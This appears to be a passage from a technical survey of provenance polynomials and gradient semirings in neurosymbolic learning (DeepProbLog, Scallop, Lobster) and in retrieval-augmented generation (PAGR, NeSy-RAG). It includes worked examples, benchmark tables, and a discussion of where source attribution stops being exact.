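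Whether a full polynomial escapes the theorem depends on what it retains. For questions about deletion, it does. The record 10p − 20pq gives p a Shapley value of 10 − 10 = 0, yet deleting p changes the output from −10 to 0, as the polynomial shows. For small changes, a polynomial that is valid only for deletions does no better than the scores, since all three models above have the record p⊗1. The record with its comparison left unexpanded does distinguish them. For the third model and non-negative p, it is

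p⊗4 + [p⊗1 + 1⊗(−½) > 0]·(p⊗(−6) + 1⊗3),

and p = 1.1 gives 0.8, the correct lower output. But evaluating this record amounts to rerunning the network, which is also what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend: define the question, then query the model repeatedly at the relevant inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, one model may use only the first and another only the second. Their predictions on that data are identical, but their provenance records are p and q, so provenance is faithful to each model but not stable across them.

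### Attribution for data streams

Database researchers are also borrowing from attribution. Systems that process continuous streams of events can't always store a token for every row. At a million events per second, a provenance graph gains 3.6 billion nodes an hour from incoming events alone. *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how much each source contributed in each time window, and cites the attribution of neural network outputs as a precedent. In the paper's example, one processing step receives 450, 775 and 775 records from three earlier steps, and the system stores three links instead of 2,000.

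These totals make it possible to compare a source's contribution from one hour to the next with little computation. But Kosyfaki and colleagues acknowledge that the totals can't identify individual records or distinguish between paths that contribute equally, which still requires row-level provenance. The totals also don't show whether two streams were alternatives or were both necessary, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if one stopped.

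## Systems that keep the provenance outside the network

A neural network is often one step in a longer computation. An image classifier may pass its results to a program that does arithmetic, and a language model may write its answer from rows that a database returned. The steps around the network are queries and logical rules, so the database theorems can apply to them even if the network is a black box.

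### The sum of two recognised digits

The first program listed in *DeepProbLog* (2018) adds two handwritten digits. For each image, a network assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. A logical rule then defines the sum as Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and X + Y = Z. The training labels give only the sums, not the individual digits.

Let the token aᵢ stand for "the first image shows i" and bⱼ for "the second image shows j". The answer "the sum is 3" has the provenance polynomial

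a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀.

Suppose the network gives these probabilities, with nothing left for larger digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The polynomial evaluates to 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.37. Its derivative with respect to a₁ is b₂, or 0.5, which is also the probability of a sum of 3 when the first image is certain to show a 1. The polynomial is linear in each token, so this derivative gives the exact effect of deleting a₁. Setting a₁ to 0 leaves 0.37 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.07.

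*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) computes the value and all the derivatives together, using the gradient semiring. Its elements are pairs of a probability and a list of derivatives:

(p, u) ⊕ (q, v) = (p + q, u + v)

(p, u) ⊗ (q, v) = (pq, qu + pv)

This is the multiplication rule of the expectation semiring again. The fact a₁ has value 0.6 and b₂ has value 0.5, each with a derivative of 1 with respect to itself. Their product is 0.30, with derivatives of 0.5 with respect to a₁ and 0.6 with respect to b₂.

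Ordinary backpropagation then trains the network. If the correct sum is 3, the loss is −log 0.37. The classifier turns raw scores into probabilities with softmax, so the slope of this loss with respect to the first image's score for 1 is 0.6 − 0.30/0.37, or about −0.21. The slopes for 0, 2 and 3 are positive, so a training step raises the score for 1 and lowers the others. In this way the network can learn to read digits from sums alone.

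The record traces the answer back only as far as the network's output. It shows that the answer relied heavily on reading the first image as a 1, but not which pixels led to that reading.

### Proofs that overlap

Adding the four products gave a correct probability because an image shows only one digit, so no two of the combinations can both be true. Proofs in other programs may overlap. In an example from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Mary calls if she hears the alarm (probability 0.5), and an earthquake (0.2) or a burglary (0.1) sets the alarm off. Her call has two proofs, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05. Their sum is 0.15, which exceeds the correct value of 0.14 because it double-counts the case where both an earthquake and a burglary occur.

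DeepProbLog avoids the error by storing the record as a Boolean formula and compiling it into a circuit with mutually exclusive alternatives, as Shi and colleagues did with binary networks. Addition and multiplication in that circuit give a probability of 0.14, and the gradient semiring gives derivatives of 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.40 for the burglary. Both derivatives would be 0.5 if the alternatives were not made mutually exclusive.

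Exact probabilities take a lot of computation, because the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The number of proofs can also grow quickly. A sum of two digits has at most 10, a sum of three at most 75, and a sum of four at most 670.

### Keeping the best k proofs

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language that lets the programmer take annotations from any semiring, extended with a rule for negation and a test for when to stop applying recursive rules. Recursion is useful for tasks such as finding a path through a maze, but a path can go round a loop any number of times, so the fact that two points are connected can have infinitely many derivations. To guarantee a stable result, Li and colleagues require that a + ab = a, a law that provenance polynomials don't satisfy. Under this law, a proof that uses unnecessary facts adds nothing to the annotation.

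Scallop's recommended starting option keeps at most the k most probable proofs per answer and discards the rest at every step. The table compares it with exact computation on the digit example. The last row uses another Scallop option, which takes the maximum for plus and the minimum for times.

| Annotation | Value for "the sum is 3" | Derivative for a₁ | for a₂ | for a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
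| Best three proofs | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best proof only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum and minimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding proofs saves a great deal of time, because no record grows beyond k proofs however many exist. Li and colleagues measured the average training time in seconds for one pass over the data:

| Task | Best 3 proofs | Best 10 proofs | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
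| Sum of two digits | 72 | 185 | 21,430 |
| Sum of three digits | 71 | 1,430 | 30,898 |
| Sum of four digits | 77 | 4,329 | timed out |

They report no loss of accuracy on these tasks. In a maze game, keeping only the best proof was enough to reach a 99.4% success rate after 50 training games, while a network without a logic program reached 84.9% after 50,000. However, the logic program already contained the rules of the game, which the plain network had to learn.

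The approximation has three drawbacks. First, when the program has no negation, the result is only a lower bound on the probability. Second, facts outside the retained proofs get no gradient through the logic program, so training proceeds as if the retained proofs were the only possible explanations. Third, the gradient for a fact in a retained proof can be too large. With one proof, the slope for the first image's score for 1 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, almost twice the exact value. If the image actually shows a 2, this pushes the network in the wrong direction almost twice as hard.

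Third, the distributive law can fail when proofs share facts. Suppose x has probability 0.5 and y has probability 0.4. The condition "(x or y) and y" is equivalent to y, so its probability is 0.4. But a system that keeps only one proof at each step reduces "x or y" to x, and the result is "x and y", with probability 0.2. Writing the same condition as "(x and y) or y" gives the correct 0.4. Two equivalent programs can therefore produce different probabilities and gradients, which the first theorem about provenance semirings rules out for exact records.

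Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, measured how closely approximate gradients match the exact ones before training, when most probabilities are near ½. On a set of logical constraints for self-driving cars, the gradient from the single best explanation had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the exact gradient. Using 100 explanations, chosen to jointly cover as much probability as possible, raised this only to 0.69. A much faster approximation, which treats the constraints as independent, reached 0.92.

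These formulas list conditions that must all hold, whereas Scallop lists alternative proofs, so the results may not carry over to Scallop. The problem also shrinks as the network becomes confident, because a single explanation then often accounts for most of the probability.

### Engines for larger data

Scallop's logic runs on ordinary processors while the network runs on graphics processors. In *Lobster*, Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025) moved the logic to graphics processors too and made it 5.3 times faster than Scallop on average across eight applications. For training, Lobster keeps only the best proof, which they found sufficient for many programs. The gain for a complete system can be smaller. On the task of deciding whether a dashed line connects two dots, total training time fell from 41 hours to 32.

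ProvSQL is designed for large tables and makes queries take roughly two to three times as long. Sen and colleagues also tried ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends, on the simplest query in their benchmark. It ran out of memory on a one-gigabyte database and had not finished after five hours on a 100-megabyte one. ProbLog loads the data into main memory and lacks the usual query optimisation.

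ProvSQL also scaled better than GProM, another current provenance system. Sen and colleagues credit this to ProvSQL's compact circuits. The older system MayBMS was competitive at computing probabilities for the queries it supports. An application that gives a language model the results of a ProvSQL query can therefore keep an exact record of how each row arose, with moderate overhead.

### Answers from retrieved documents

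In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them in the language model's prompt. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes using provenance polynomials to control what such a system may present to the model as established.

They give a token to each base fact, meaning a statement that the system has accepted on the evidence of a source. Logical rules derive further facts, whose polynomials record the derivations. For example, one source says that claim A supports claim B (token x₁), and another says that B uses a certain method (x₂). A rule then derives that A uses the method. If a third source says so directly (x₃), the full record is

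x₁x₂ + x₃.

Withdrawing the third source sets x₃ to 0, but the fact can still be derived from the first two sources together, through the term x₁x₂. The same calculation can identify facts that depend on a single source.

Learned components choose where to search and how to rank the results, but a fact is certified only if it has a derivation that a simple program can check. Wang and Wu prove that this requirement holds whichever search model, ranking method or language model an engineer uses. If the sources are correct and the rules are valid, every certified fact is true. They acknowledge that their result follows almost immediately from the design, and regard its main value as practical, because engineers can replace a learned component without re-examining the guarantee.

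The paper also proves that the system can miss a certified fact only if the search started in the wrong place, the fact was too many steps away, or the permitted types of path did not lead to it. The paper is entirely theoretical and does not measure accuracy, speed or any other benefit.

Wang and Wu name *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) as the closest existing implementation of part of their design. *NeSy-RAG* uses a language model to translate each retrieved passage into a small program in the logic language Prolog. A question becomes a query to these programs, and the execution trace links every rule and fact to the passage it came from. The trace contains less information than a provenance polynomial because it follows one execution and need not list every alternative derivation.

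The system prompts the user for missing information, such as a date of birth. If the user can't answer, the system applies the deletion test to a logical formula by evaluating the query with the missing fact set to true and then to false. It reports that it needs more information only if the results differ.

Gann and Gertz tested the system on 8,276 questions about British government rules, each with one target passage and two distractors:

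| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, same language model | 42.8% |
| Ordinary retrieval, larger language model | 53.7% |
| NeSy-RAG | 61.1% |
| Same language model, given the target passage and all user information | 64.1% |
| System trained for this task | 77.9% |

NeSy-RAG recognised 61% of the cases where essential information was missing, compared with 19% for ordinary retrieval with the same model. These figures measure the answers, not the attributions, so they don't show whether the linked passages contain the rules.

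The paper's sample program contains a rule that its source passage does not state. The passage says that people who meet two conditions may be able to claim an allowance. The program adds that anyone who fails either condition is not eligible, because the language model was instructed to write the negative version of every rule. If the program answered "no" based on this rule, the trace would attribute that answer to the passage.

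Wang and Wu anticipate this kind of error. They distinguish what a passage states from what a model extracts from it, and they require an independent check before an extracted statement becomes a base fact. They also recommend reporting how often that check fails. Even a perfect polynomial over wrongly extracted facts only identifies the document in which the model made the mistake.

### Where the record stops

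The same problem arises when the model writes the final answer. Suppose the prompt contains two passages, p and q, that both state a person's birthplace, and the model answers correctly. The record outside the network shows only that the system supplied p and q, so it is the same in all of the following cases.

| How the model produced the answer | Correct record | Answer after removing p |
|---|---|---|
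| It answers only when both passages agree | pq | lost |
| Either passage is enough | p + q | kept |
| It relied only on q | q | kept |
| It remembered the fact from training | 1 | kept |

The provenance is therefore exact up to the point where a network reads or writes text. After that, it identifies the documents supplied, but not the ones that determined the wording. A citation in the answer doesn't identify those either, since the model generates it along with the rest of the text. In the last two cases, the model could cite p, and a reader who checked would find that p supports the answer, even though removing p wouldn't change the answer.

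Retrieval also complicates deletion. If the system always supplies the two highest-ranked passages, removing one of them from the collection lets the third-ranked passage take its place. Whether the third passage appears in the prompt then depends on another passage being absent, which no positive query can express. One therefore has to specify whether a deletion removes a passage from the prompt or from the whole collection.

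One can test whether a cited passage mattered by removing it from the prompt, generating the answer again and comparing the two answers. The test also requires removing pairs of passages together, in case either one is enough, and controlling for random variation between answers. Neither of these two papers reports such a test, so neither shows how often a linked source changed an answer. One measure that Wang and Wu propose is whether the supplied context supports each claim in the answer, but all four cases in the table would pass it.

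Relevance propagation, an attribution method that looks inside the network, might not fill the gap. In film-review tests by You and colleagues, it predicted the effects of removing single words only weakly to moderately, and the tests did not cover whole passages or generated answers.
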